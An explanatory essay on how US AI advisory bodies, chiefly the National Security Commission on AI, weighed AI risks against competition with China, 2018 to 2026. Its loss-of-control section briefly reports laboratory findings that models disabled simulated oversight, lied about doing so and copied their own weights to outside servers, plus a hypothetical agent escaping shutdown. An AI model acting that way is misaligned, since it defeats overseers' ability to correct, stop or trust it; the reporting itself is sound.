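# How competition with China changed which AI risks US advisory bodies put first, 2018 to 2026

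## What advisory bodies do, and how to tell which risks they put first

Since 2018, presidents and members of Congress have repeatedly asked outside experts which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) the United States should deal with first. The experts have answered through advisory bodies, which are commissions, committees, boards and councils that recommend policy to the president, an agency or Congress but cannot make rules. These bodies have disagreed about which risks should come first. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018, worried most that China would overtake the United States. Others gave priority to harm to people whom AI systems misjudge or watch, weapons that AI might help someone build, or systems that nobody could switch off.

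China comes up so often because no other country rivals the United States as closely in AI development. American developers produced 64.5 percent of the notable AI models of 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2 percent, by one count in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

### Who creates these bodies, and what becomes of their advice

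Many federal advisory bodies work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Congress passed it because committees had multiplied and their procedures were inconsistent and often opaque (Stuessy and Marchsteiner 2024). Their Congressional Research Service report, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counts 1,021 committees under the Act in fiscal year 2023. Statutes required 58 percent of them, presidential directives required 3 percent, and agencies set up the rest. The Act does not specify who picks the members, and the head of the sponsoring agency does so unless a statute or presidential order names someone else.

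The rules in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) mostly cover how open committees must be and when they expire. A committee cannot meet until it has filed a charter that gives its purpose, expected cost and the official it reports to. It dissolves after two years unless the president or the agency renews it, or Congress has set a different term. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and its sponsors must ensure that neither they nor special interests improperly influence its conclusions. Meetings are open to the public. The agency head can close a session, for instance to protect trade secrets, but must give written reasons. A federal employee attends every meeting and may end it.

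The two-year limit matters most for committees created by executive order, a president's binding instruction to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke. The renewal order in the Federal Register (2025) extended 21 committees until September 2027, down from 37 in the 2023 order. A committee created by statute is harder to abolish, but it cannot operate without a current charter.

Some bodies fall outside the Act. It does not cover groups made up entirely of federal employees, so a task force of officials can deliberate in private, and Congress can exempt other committees, as the Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* explains. Congress also creates temporary commissions that report to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) counts more than 170 since 1989. Members of Congress appoint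 some or all of the commissioners, who may meet in private.

This advice is not binding. Under the Act, only the president or a federal officer decides what to do with a recommendation. When a presidential committee publishes a report, the president has a year to tell Congress what he will do about it or why he will do nothing. No such duty applies to other committees' reports. Congress may also ignore the commissions it creates. Critics complain that it mostly does, and that it creates them to avoid blame for hard decisions. Five times, Congress limited its own discretion by giving a commission's list of military bases to close a fast track to a vote. Ordinarily, a recommendation becomes binding only when Congress, the president or an agency adopts it in a statute, executive order or regulation.

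### Four kinds of harm

The risks in advisory reports fall roughly into four groups. *Misuse* is harm caused by a person, group or state deliberately using AI to attack, deceive or build weapons. For example, a gang might use a chatbot to write code that locks up a hospital's files. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and in one competition an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

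An *accident* is harm from a system that fails, or behaves in ways its operators did not intend, while people can still stop or correct it. If a medical chatbot gives a patient a dangerous answer, the harm counts as an accident because the clinic can withdraw the chatbot the next day. The same report describes a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical responses. Agents make such failures harder to catch in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes mounting incidents involving agents and attributes them partly to immature safety practices.

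*Loss of control* is harm from a system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot reliably stop or correct. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it similarly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares the Code's definition with a stricter one from the international report, under which no clear path back to control remains. An example would be an agent that copies itself to outside servers when its operators try to shut it down, and keeps running there. Researchers have seen parts of this behavior in the laboratory. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers.

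The international report judged that the systems of the time could not bring about the full loss-of-control scenario. But it used evidence published before December 2025, and agents have since become more powerful and more common. Experts have not settled the question, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 already includes loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most capable models must report.

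*Rights harm* is discrimination, unlawful surveillance, loss of privacy or denial of due process that results from the use of AI. For example, a state's software might mark a family as likely fraudsters and stop its benefits, with no caseworker able to explain why or hear an appeal. This can happen without any attack, and even when the software works as its buyers intended. The international report has no chapter for this group of risks. Its three headings are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as lost jobs, and choosing these headings is already a partial ranking of the risks.

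AI could destabilize nuclear deterrence or the balance of power in cyberspace. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) pointed out in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this danger fits neither the misuse category nor the accident category. A hurried race between two countries also fits neither.

A single tool can raise several of these risks at once. For example, a border crossing might use a face recognition gate to compare each traveler with a passport photo. It is an accident if bad lighting makes the gate reject a valid passport. It is a rights harm if the gate wrongly rejects dark-skinned travelers more often than others, or if the agency unlawfully keeps the images to track people. It is misuse if a smuggler fools the gate with an AI-generated blend of two faces, or if a foreign intelligence service steals the images and uses AI to identify dissidents. Loss of control is barely a risk with a gate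 that only compares pictures, and would require something closer to an AI agent that runs the whole crossing and ignores the officers' commands.

### Three ways of framing the danger

A board that examined this gate would still have to decide what to write about first, and its decision would depend on what it considered the main danger.

The *competition framing* treats a rival state overtaking the United States in AI as the chief danger, and judges other risks by their effect on that contest. Its proponents argue that AI is so general that a lead could carry over into weapons, intelligence and economic growth all at once, so a country that fell behind might never catch up. They also argue that the leader can write the technical standards, sell the systems that other countries run on and decide which safeguards are built in. If democracies slow down alone, on this view, the dangerous systems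 will still be built, but under a government that answers to no independent court or voter. Proponents conclude that safety or privacy rules that lose the United States its lead would undermine the safety or privacy they were meant to protect.

An obvious reply to the competition framing is that haste creates risks of its own. A company that holds a model back for more testing can lose customers to a less careful competitor. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same trade-off for governments, particularly when they believe that other countries are not taking comparable precautions. A lead also protects people only if the country ahead uses it to pause for testing when it matters, and a government that treats every month as decisive will never pause. Defenders of the competition framing can answer that only the country in front has time to pause. Much then depends on how large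 the lead is and whether the rival would pause too or use the time to pull ahead, both of which are hard to establish from outside.

The *rights framing* treats harm to the people subjected to AI systems, including those run by their own government, as the chief danger. Its best argument is that the victims already exist and cannot opt out. A traveler cannot choose another border agency, and an American lead over China does not help someone whom an automated border gate has wrongly turned away. Its answer to the competition case is that if the contest with an authoritarian state is about how governments treat people, an American agency that adopts mass surveillance to win has given up what it was defending. Its weakness is that rules built around today's victims may miss a danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

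In the *safety framing*, the chief danger is the harm that advanced AI could do through misuse, accident or loss of control. This danger does not depend on who builds the AI, because a stolen model works as well for the thief as for its maker, and a system that its makers cannot stop does not benefit the country that built it. Nobody can count on learning by trial and error, either. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Senate in 2023 that society "may only have a few chances of getting the alignment right". Alignment is the match between a system's goals and human intentions.

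*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects his testimony along with statements from both countries. Chinese scientists expressed similar fears, and the United States, China and 27 other governments signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which names both misuse and unintended problems of control. Wasil and Durgin looked for people who were worried, using a method they call subjective, so their collection shows that the concern exists in both countries but not how common it is. Other experts consider catastrophic loss of control implausible because they believe that systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them first. Rules written early, with little evidence, may also be ineffective or harmful.

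### Five signs of a risk ranking

Few of these bodies published a numbered list of risks, so any order of priority is an interpretation that readers can dispute. Readers can check it against the documents by looking for five signs.

1. **The mandate**, or what the statute or order told the body to study. This reveals the sponsor's priorities more than the members', which makes a departure from it especially informative.
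2. **Order and space**: which risk comes first in the document, and how many pages it gets.
3. **Concreteness**: whether a recommendation carries money, a deadline, a named official or draft legal text. "Congress should fund tests of every border gate by June" is a higher priority than "agencies should consider fairness".
4. **Where the danger sits**, in the adversary or in America's own systems. Four senators whom Wasil and Durgin quote warned in 2024 of misuse by "foreign adversaries, terrorists, and less sophisticated bad actors". Bengio's testimony placed the danger in the AI system itself.
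5. **Which goal yields** when two conflict. If the border gates are due to open in summer and tests find unequal error rates, does the body recommend opening them or waiting?

When the signs disagree, the fifth deserves the most weight, because a body can praise two goals without ranking them until they conflict. That sign may be missing, though, because a committee can reach consensus by not mentioning the conflict.

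The order in which a document lists risks and the space it gives each one can mislead if used alone to judge priority. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much. It uses an AI model's coding of 684 laws, bills, orders and agency documents from January 2020 to January 2026. A risk got the top score only if the document set out measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

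| Risk in the count | Nearest group | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | Accident | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | None of the four | 251 | 41 |
| Compromise of privacy | Rights harm | 184 | 48 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Misuse | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | Rights harm | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Loss of control | 38 | 10 |

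Competitive dynamics get almost three times as many mentions as discrimination, but the two nearly tie when counted by detailed measures. For the coding, researchers compared AI models with human reviewers on only six documents, and the collection mixes enacted rules with proposals, so small differences mean little. The collection also covers federal documents of every kind, not just advisory reports. Still, the gap between 251 and 41 is large enough to justify reading the third sign separately from the second.

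The National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress provided for in a 2020 law, is one example. *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a web page from NIST, the standards agency that supports the committee, lists thirteen topics on which the law asks for advice. American competitiveness comes first, accountability and legal rights come twelfth, and neither misuse nor loss of control appears by name. The mandate and the order of topics both point toward competition. The other signs add little, because the list doesn't attach money or a deadline to any topic, name an adversary, or say what should happen if competitiveness and legal rights conflict. A fair reading is that competition comes first and rights are included but rank low. This reading is tentative, since the members could rearrange both in their own reports. As of July 2026, NIST adds that members may also have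 to advise on topics from the White House's AI Action Plan, and the ones it names are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

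## The National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside executives and scientists who advised the secretary of defense, approved five principles for the military's use of AI. Systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last two address accidents. A reliable system has a defined purpose, and the Pentagon tests its safety and robustness for that purpose throughout its service life. A governable system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic safeguard can switch it off if it starts to escalate a fight or does something else unintended. The Pentagon adopted an edited version of the principles in February 2020.

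Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired both the board and the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which worked over the same period and put competition with China first. Because he led both, the difference in their priorities probably comes more from their assignments than from his opinions. The board had to write ethical principles, while Congress had given the commission a different task.

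### The mandate and the members

Congress created the commission in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, for fiscal year 2019. The commission had to consider how to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" and related technologies to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States".

NSCAI's *Preface* summarizes the law, listing national competitiveness first and the means of keeping a technological advantage second. Risks of military use come sixth and ethical concerns seventh. The future evolution of AI, the closest item to loss of control, comes last. The clause on military risk was still fairly specific. It covered American as well as foreign systems and, as quoted in The Cipher Brief, mentioned "international humanitarian law, and escalation dynamics". The commission was to consider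 these risks as part of a mandate mainly to "advance" AI.

Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Four members held senior posts at companies that sell computing to the government: Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientist and Andrew Moore led AI at Google Cloud. Gilman Louie had founded In-Q-Tel, which invests in start-ups for US intelligence agencies. Others came from universities and research laboratories, and Mignon Clyburn had been a federal communications regulator. The full list in NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* includes nobody from a civil liberties group.

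Some members had money at stake. *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021) points out that their companies competed for Pentagon work such as the $10 billion JEDI cloud contract, and that Schmidt had invested in the defense contractor Rebellion Defense. VentureBeat reported that Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11, which deal with military AI and research funding, because of perceived conflicts of interest. These interests make the commission's call for more spending weaker evidence than the same call from people with nothing to gain, although the advice may still be sincere and correct.

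### Misuse by adversaries

The commissioners approved their 756-page final report on March 1, 2021. It has 16 chapters in two halves, one on defending the country and one on winning the technology competition.

Chapter 1 of NSCAI's *The Final Report* is about misuse. According to the report's outline, AI transforms existing threats, creates new ones and emboldens adversaries, including non-state groups, to exploit weaknesses in an open society. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort in future conflicts". They expected states, criminals and terrorists to launch AI-powered cyberattacks and turn commercial drones into smart weapons, and believed that hostile states were already spreading AI-enabled disinformation.

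The commission's main remedy was more AI. Schmidt and Work wrote in their letter that the United States could not defend itself "without ubiquitous AI capabilities and new warfighting paradigms". This ties misuse to competition with China, because it makes a lead in AI the best protection against an enemy's AI. The link is weaker for criminal misuse, because the same letter describes AI as often open-source and spreading fast, and a lead over China does little to stop a criminal from downloading a tool. Some of the recommendations in chapter 1 would still help against criminals, such as research on detecting faked media and on automated cyber defense.

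### Autonomous weapons and escalation

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, chapter 4 of the commission's report, sets out four judgments about autonomous weapons. The first is that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if they are properly designed and tested and a human authorizes their use. Once a commander has authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can complete the later steps without a human approving each one. Humans should renew their approval often in a city, where conditions change quickly, and less often underwater or in space. The commissioners opposed requiring approval at every step because it might push commanders toward unguided weapons that kill more bystanders. They also hoped that better target recognition would save civilians, and cited a study finding that in Afghanistan, misidentified targets accounted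 for about half of the incidents in which American forces caused civilian casualties.

The second judgment is that existing Pentagon procedures can ensure safe and lawful use. A 2012 directive requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service. The third is that there is little evidence that America's competitors have equally rigorous procedures. The commissioners inferred this partly from the fact that neither Russia nor China had published anything like the directive, though either could have had strict procedures that it kept secret. They also had some direct evidence, since Russia had used poorly performing robotic vehicles in Syria and a Chinese company was advertising an exported drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes.

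In its fourth judgment, the commission rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons for three reasons. States had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. Nobody could check compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons, which governments would refuse to allow. Russian or Chinese promises "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would bind only the countries that keep their word. The commission left room for rules on specific types of weapon if inspectors could later verify compliance.

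Yet the commission also wanted a pledge that nobody could verify. It recommended that the United States state publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and that it press Russia and China to do the same. The commissioners admitted the verification problem but expected the pledges to help anyway, because a country that is less afraid of a rival's automated launch system has less reason to build its own. If that reasoning holds, the lack of verification cannot be the whole case against a ban on autonomous weapons. The case must also depend on what the United States would give up, since the nuclear pledge restated existing American policy, while a ban would have taken away weapons that the military wanted.

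The rest of the chapter treats escalation as a serious accident risk. Two countries' systems could interact in untested ways, or a machine could misread a signal, and the pace of automated fighting would leave people little time to de-escalate. The commission proposed talks with Russia and China, an agreement on autonomous incidents modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and "automated escalation tripwires" that would stop a system from escalating without human approval. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) traces several of these ideas to arms control experts who met commission representatives in November 2020. Critics could evidently change the advice when they asked for safeguards that left the weapons in place.

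Just Security criticized the chapter for saying too little about civilians. An unpredictable weapon endangers people in a war zone even if it does not lead two powers into a larger war.

### Loss of control

Loss of control did not get its own chapter. The phrase appears in chapter 4, where the commissioners discuss locks that would stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming a weapon. They suggest sharing such locks with Russia and China to prevent "proliferation or loss of control" of autonomous weapons, much as the United States once shared with the Soviet Union devices that prevent unauthorized arming of nuclear weapons. The danger seems to be that the wrong people could use a weapon. The commissioners also mention "uncontrollable conflict escalation", meaning that a war could escalate out of control, which could happen even if every machine worked as its designers intended.

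This was less of an oversight in 2021 than it looks now. The systems that worried the commission mostly recognized objects and classified data, and an image classifier cannot resist its operators. Still, Congress had included the future evolution of AI among the commission's topics. Three groups concerned about catastrophes, including the Future of Life Institute (2020), also urged the commission to give pandemics and other non-traditional dangers a larger place in its main work.

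### Reliability and civil rights

Chapter 7 covers accidents under the term "justified confidence", which the commission borrowed from an international engineering standard. Confidence is justified when there are good grounds, such as test results, for expecting a system to perform as intended. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* reports that those grounds were often missing. AI systems were brittle near the limits of their competence, and it was hard to tell in advance where the limits lay. People trusted machines too much in some settings and too little in others. Agencies had no common measure of trustworthiness, and the commissioners wanted "an entirely new type" of testing. Chapter 4, however, assures readers that existing Pentagon procedures were good enough. The two chapters are consistent only if the Pentagon updates its tests before it fields the weapons, and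 chapter 4 does refer readers to chapter 7 for the updates.

Under the recommendations, each national security agency and each branch of the armed forces would appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI, a job that only the Defense Department had filled. Engineers would stress-test systems and design them so that one failed part would not bring down the rest. Employees would be able to report irresponsible development, and people harmed by a system could appeal.

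The commissioners' first reason for all this was adoption. If systems often fail, they wrote, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not pay for them. They also wanted agencies to fix flaws in time to prevent "inadvertent disasters". The adoption argument works well when unreliability slows adoption. It gives less protection when a system rarely fails, or when its failures harm people its buyers never meet.

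In Chapter 8, *Upholding Democratic Values*, NSCAI warned that AI can combine scattered records into a revealing picture of someone's life, that companies hold much of the data, and that biased systems had already caused problems in law enforcement. It cited evidence that face recognition was least accurate for women of color. It wanted automated border screening to show officers only information they may lawfully see and not to single out travelers impermissibly by race or religion.

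The chapter's specific proposals were stronger than its general language. They included mandatory risk and impact assessments, independent auditing, wider powers for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (a federal watchdog that reviews counterterrorism programs) and a task force to recommend legal restrictions. The proposals applied to the government's own AI, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) noted that lawmakers could extend them to private companies.

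The commission declined to say which uses should be off limits. It wrote that it would "not endeavor to draw all of the lines", though some senators were then backing a moratorium on government face recognition (Defense One, 2021). In The Hill's *Caution ahead*, two members of the privacy board and members of the commission argued for the task force. They worried that agencies could buy location trails and scraped photos of faces without a warrant and feed them into AI systems.

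### The technology competition

The second half of the report, eight chapters on competition with China, calls for a White House council on technological competitiveness, more skilled immigration, more research money, stronger patents, domestic chip factories and tighter protection of American technology, including export controls. Schmidt and Work called China a peer in many areas of AI and wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with it. They called it a contest of values because China used AI for repression and surveillance. They treated protecting rights as another reason to win, but the rights they saw at risk were mainly those of people under an authoritarian government.

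The spending requests in NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* show the priorities most plainly.

| Proposal | Chapter | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Defense AI research and development | 2 | $8 billion a year |
| Civilian AI research and development | 11 | $2 billion in fiscal 2022, doubling yearly to $32 billion in 2026 |
| Grants for chip factories | 13 | $15 billion in total |
| All items on emerging threats | 1 | $152 million to $172 million a year |
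| Responsible AI officials and their staff | 7 | $21.5 million a year |
| Outside testing of systems that could affect people in the US | 8 | $1.2 million a year |
| Autonomous weapons and escalation | 4 | No line |

Defense research alone would get about 350 times as much money as the recommendations in chapters 7 and 8 together. That ratio exaggerates the difference in priority, because a rule requiring impact assessments costs far less than a chip factory, however much a government cares about it. The commission also asked in chapter 7 for some of the new research money to go toward security and robustness. But it did not reserve a share for them, so the agencies could decide how much safety research to fund.

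The deadlines support the same conclusion. The commission said that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and that the intelligence agencies should aim to automate many tasks fully by 2030. Its summaries of chapters 7 and 8 set no comparable dates. The two sides differ less in legal drafting. The commission supplied draft statutes and executive orders with its report, and it wrote a "Blueprint for Action", a list of detailed steps, for every chapter except chapter 4, which contains its own steps. Agencies that wanted to carry out the recommendations in chapters 7 and 8 therefore had instructions for doing so.

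NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) devotes similar numbers of pages to autonomous weapons and escalation (nine), AI in warfare (eight) and civil rights (seven). The order of topics is a slightly better guide to its priorities. The report begins with misuse and ends its first half with reliability and civil rights. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) had put ethics last of six topics.

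The commission saw danger both in the United States and in its rivals. Chapters 7 and 8 are about American systems, but in chapter 4 the commissioners trusted American weapons procedures and placed most of the risk in Russian and Chinese ones.

The clearest evidence is how the commission chose between conflicting goals. It preferred autonomous weapons to a treaty. It wrote that agencies' ability to use AI for security "must be preserved" for lawful and legitimate uses. It also accepted that any agency deploying AI must tolerate some false matches, and proposed better ways for people to seek redress. This suggests that a border gate that wrongly rejects some travelers more often than others should be put into use with a better appeals process, although the commission's demand for fairness testing might delay it. Nuclear launch is the exception, because the commission put human control before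 speed.

A reasonable ranking of the commission's concerns puts competition first, followed by misuse, accidents and rights harm. Loss of control barely appears. Accidents and rights harm are close enough that a reader could swap them.

### The critics and the commission's answer

Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), objected to the timing. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, he called on the government to establish civil rights protections "before these systems are widely deployed by intelligence agencies and the military". By the time a task force has reported, an agency may have trained its staff on a system, signed a long contract and come to depend on the results, which makes restrictions much harder to impose than at the start. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, welcomed the proposed assessments and audits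 but complained in *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) that the commission had asked Congress for no substantive limits on the use of AI. It also objected to the commission's refusal to back a ban on autonomous weapons.

Other critics feared an arms race. Klare saw a "distinct Cold War character" in the report, with AI in place of nuclear missiles. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) describes a similar worry that promoting military AI could set off a buildup like the one that left the United States and Russia with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

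The commission replied to both groups that its goals did not conflict. In its 2020 recommendations it said that ethics and strategic necessity were compatible, and in chapter 8 it argued that the public would not trust security agencies unless assured that they respect civil rights. Bajraktari wrote in *Letter from the Executive Director* that the staff had heard people's concerns about AI and taken them seriously. On the arms race, the commissioners argued that rivals were already building these weapons, that a ban would restrain only law-abiding countries, and that talks could reduce the chance of an unintended war.

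This argument is partly persuasive, because a country that stops building autonomous weapons alone has no assurance that others will follow. But in chapter 4 the commissioners also warned that competition could press states to field "new and untested systems" quickly, and to favor weapons that react too fast for people to oversee. They expected this chiefly of Russia and China, although their own 2025 deadline for AI readiness put pressure on the Pentagon. They could answer that American testing would withstand this pressure, but in chapter 7 they had found the existing tests inadequate. They set no matching deadline for new tests, so it was unclear whether the tests or AI readiness would come first.

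### The lawsuit over secrecy

The commission began its work in private. In September 2019, EPIC requested its records and access to its meetings, received only an acknowledgment, and sued two weeks later. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request existing government records, and on the open-meetings rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

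Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in December 2019 that the records law applied to the commission, as EPIC (2019) announced. The government then argued that a body subject to that law could not also be subject to the open-meetings law, but McFadden rejected this in June 2020. His opinion in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020) compares the commission to Janus, the Roman god who looks both backward and forward, because Congress had made it subject to one law covering existing documents and another covering future meetings. But he dismissed EPIC's claims under a third law, the Administrative Procedure Act, because it covers only agencies with substantial independent authority, which the commission lacked.

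The first public meeting followed on July 20, 2020, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). The parties settled a year later, and EPIC called the case "a great success" in Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021). The commission's preface lists transparency as one of its two guiding principles and reports five public sessions, more than 2,500 released pages and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. It does not mention the lawsuit, although all five sessions took place after the ruling.

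The timing affected the advice as well as the public's view of it. The commission had sent Congress its March 2020 recommendations, with draft legal text and a funding table, before any outsider could watch it deliberate. Openness may have improved the later work. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) complained that a 263-page draft often mentioned privacy and fairness but had no specific recommendations for putting them into practice. The final report had several, but the commission may have planned them all along rather than added them because of the critics or the court.

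### What became law

The defense act for fiscal 2020 gave the commission an extra year and new reporting dates. Congress adopted much more of its advice in the act for fiscal 2021. Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, told The Batch that lawmakers had included 19 recommendations, and ExecutiveGov (2021) repeats the commission's own figure of "over 19". This is the best count available, but both versions come from the commission, which had good reason to count generously, and a recommendation can enter a law in weakened form. The draft that CAIDP criticized had at least 64 numbered recommendations, so those adopted were a minority of the total. The Batch also states that the commission's ideas entered more than 190 laws in 2021, which cannot be right because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws that year.

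The Batch's examples from the 19 provisions are about capacity: testing recruits for computational thinking, funding civilian AI research, and training human resources departments to find AI talent. None covers the subjects of chapters 7 or 8, but so few examples cannot show what the other provisions contained.

After the final report, the commission spent its remaining months lobbying for its proposals. Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* describes a particular effort to get them into the next defense act. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247* records that the act required reports and briefings on the recommendations that concerned the Defense Department, including the funding for each activity. So the Pentagon had to report how it responded to the recommendations but could still decline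 to follow them.

The commission's largest success came in 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing. Schmidt and Work had suggested about $35 billion for the domestic chip industry. Chipmakers and many members of Congress had also campaigned for the money, so the commission deserves only part of the credit. The nuclear pledge also advanced, though it did not become law. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for human control over such decisions.

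The commission closed on October 1, 2021, but its team continued as a think tank with funding from Schmidt (Miller, 2021, *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*).

Chapters 7 and 8 led to less action. The National Academies held a workshop on justified confidence in September 2022 and published the proceedings as *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). In the defense act for fiscal 2023, Congress told the White House budget office to consider the commission's guidelines on responsible AI when writing rules for federal agencies. This was much weaker than the mandatory assessments the commission had wanted. The task force on civil liberties reappeared in a bill, the *ASSESS AI Act*, which would have given the president 90 days to appoint its members, but Congress did not pass it.

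## Civil rights and privacy advice, from the AI Bill of Rights to the Civil Rights Commission

The National Security Commission on AI wanted to protect civil rights, but mostly as part of a strategy for staying ahead of China. Three other federal bodies treated harm to Americans as the main problem. One of them, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), was far more successful than the commission at getting its civil rights ideas into rules. OSTP advises the president, and its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was not binding, but within 18 months the White House budget office had turned much of it into requirements for federal agencies.

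### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

OSTP began the project in October 2021 by arguing that the country "should clarify the rights and freedoms we expect data-driven technologies to respect", as EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022) recounts. The result, OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), came out on October 4, 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It has five principles:

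1. Safe and effective systems: developers should test a system before release, keep monitoring it, and be prepared not to use it at all.
2. Algorithmic discrimination protections: designers should check for unequal treatment, including through "proxies", which are data such as a postal code that can stand in for race.
3. Data privacy: people should have a say in how others use data about them, and systems should collect only what they need.
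4. Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached a result that affects them.
5. Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: where appropriate, people should be able to opt out in favor of a person, and to reach one when the system fails.

Most of the document is a technical companion that lists practices for each principle and examples of harm that had already happened. Hundreds of hospitals had installed a model for predicting sepsis that performed worse than its designer claimed and wore out staff with false alarms. A hiring tool trained on data from a mostly male workforce rejected women. Colorado required applicants for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone, and those without one had no easy way to reach a human. The companion also includes small-scale misuse, such as stalkers tracking people with a device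 made for finding lost property.

The Blueprint's principles cover private companies as well as government, wherever an automated system could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. But the Blueprint "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", according to its disclaimer, quoted in the CHRO Association's *White House Issues "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* (2022). The association, whose members are human resources executives, considered the Blueprint a step back from what the White House had originally called for.

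OSTP also made allowances for the police and the security agencies, writing that the Blueprint did not limit any lawful law enforcement, national security or intelligence activity. Police might have to delay or withhold notice to protect an investigation. Defense and intelligence agencies would follow their own ethical principles instead, and OSTP reasoned that courts and civil liberties watchdogs would still oversee them. These are some of the agencies that can do the most damage to a person's liberty. The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* quotes ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union, who objected that there should be "no loopholes or carve-outs". OSTP had a practical case for the notice exception, since police cannot warn a suspect that they are about to search for his face, but the same reasoning does not seem to excuse an agency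 from testing the software for bias.

### The Civil Rights Commission on face recognition

The US Commission on Civil Rights is an independent, bipartisan agency that studies discrimination and reports to the president and Congress, but it cannot make rules. In September 2024 it published a 194-page report, *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, which covers the Departments of Justice (DOJ), Homeland Security (DHS), and Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The report included HUD because local housing authorities had used federal grants to buy cameras with face recognition. The law enforcement subcommittee of the National AI Advisory Committee was working on police use of AI in the same period.

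The evidence on facial recognition's accuracy is better than the evidence on most rights harms. The commissioners relied heavily on Patrick Grother of NIST and visited a DHS laboratory in Maryland that tests biometric equipment, according to Biometric Update's *US needs facial recognition legislation, NIST guidance to protect civil rights*. Grother's team had published tests of 189 algorithms in 2019. False positives, in which software matches photos of two different people, were often 10 to 100 times as common in some demographic groups as in others. False negatives, in which it fails to match two photos of the same person, often varied by a factor of less than three. A few of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives.

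The effect of a facial recognition error depends on how an agency uses the software. At a border gate that compares a traveler with one passport photo, a false negative stops an honest traveler and a false positive lets an impostor through. When police search a database for a suspect, a false positive can put an innocent person under investigation. The largest disparities NIST found were in false positives, so they matter more for police searches than for wrongly rejected travelers. The Civil Rights Commission concluded that even the best algorithms were likely to produce false positives for Black people, people of East Asian descent, women and older adults.

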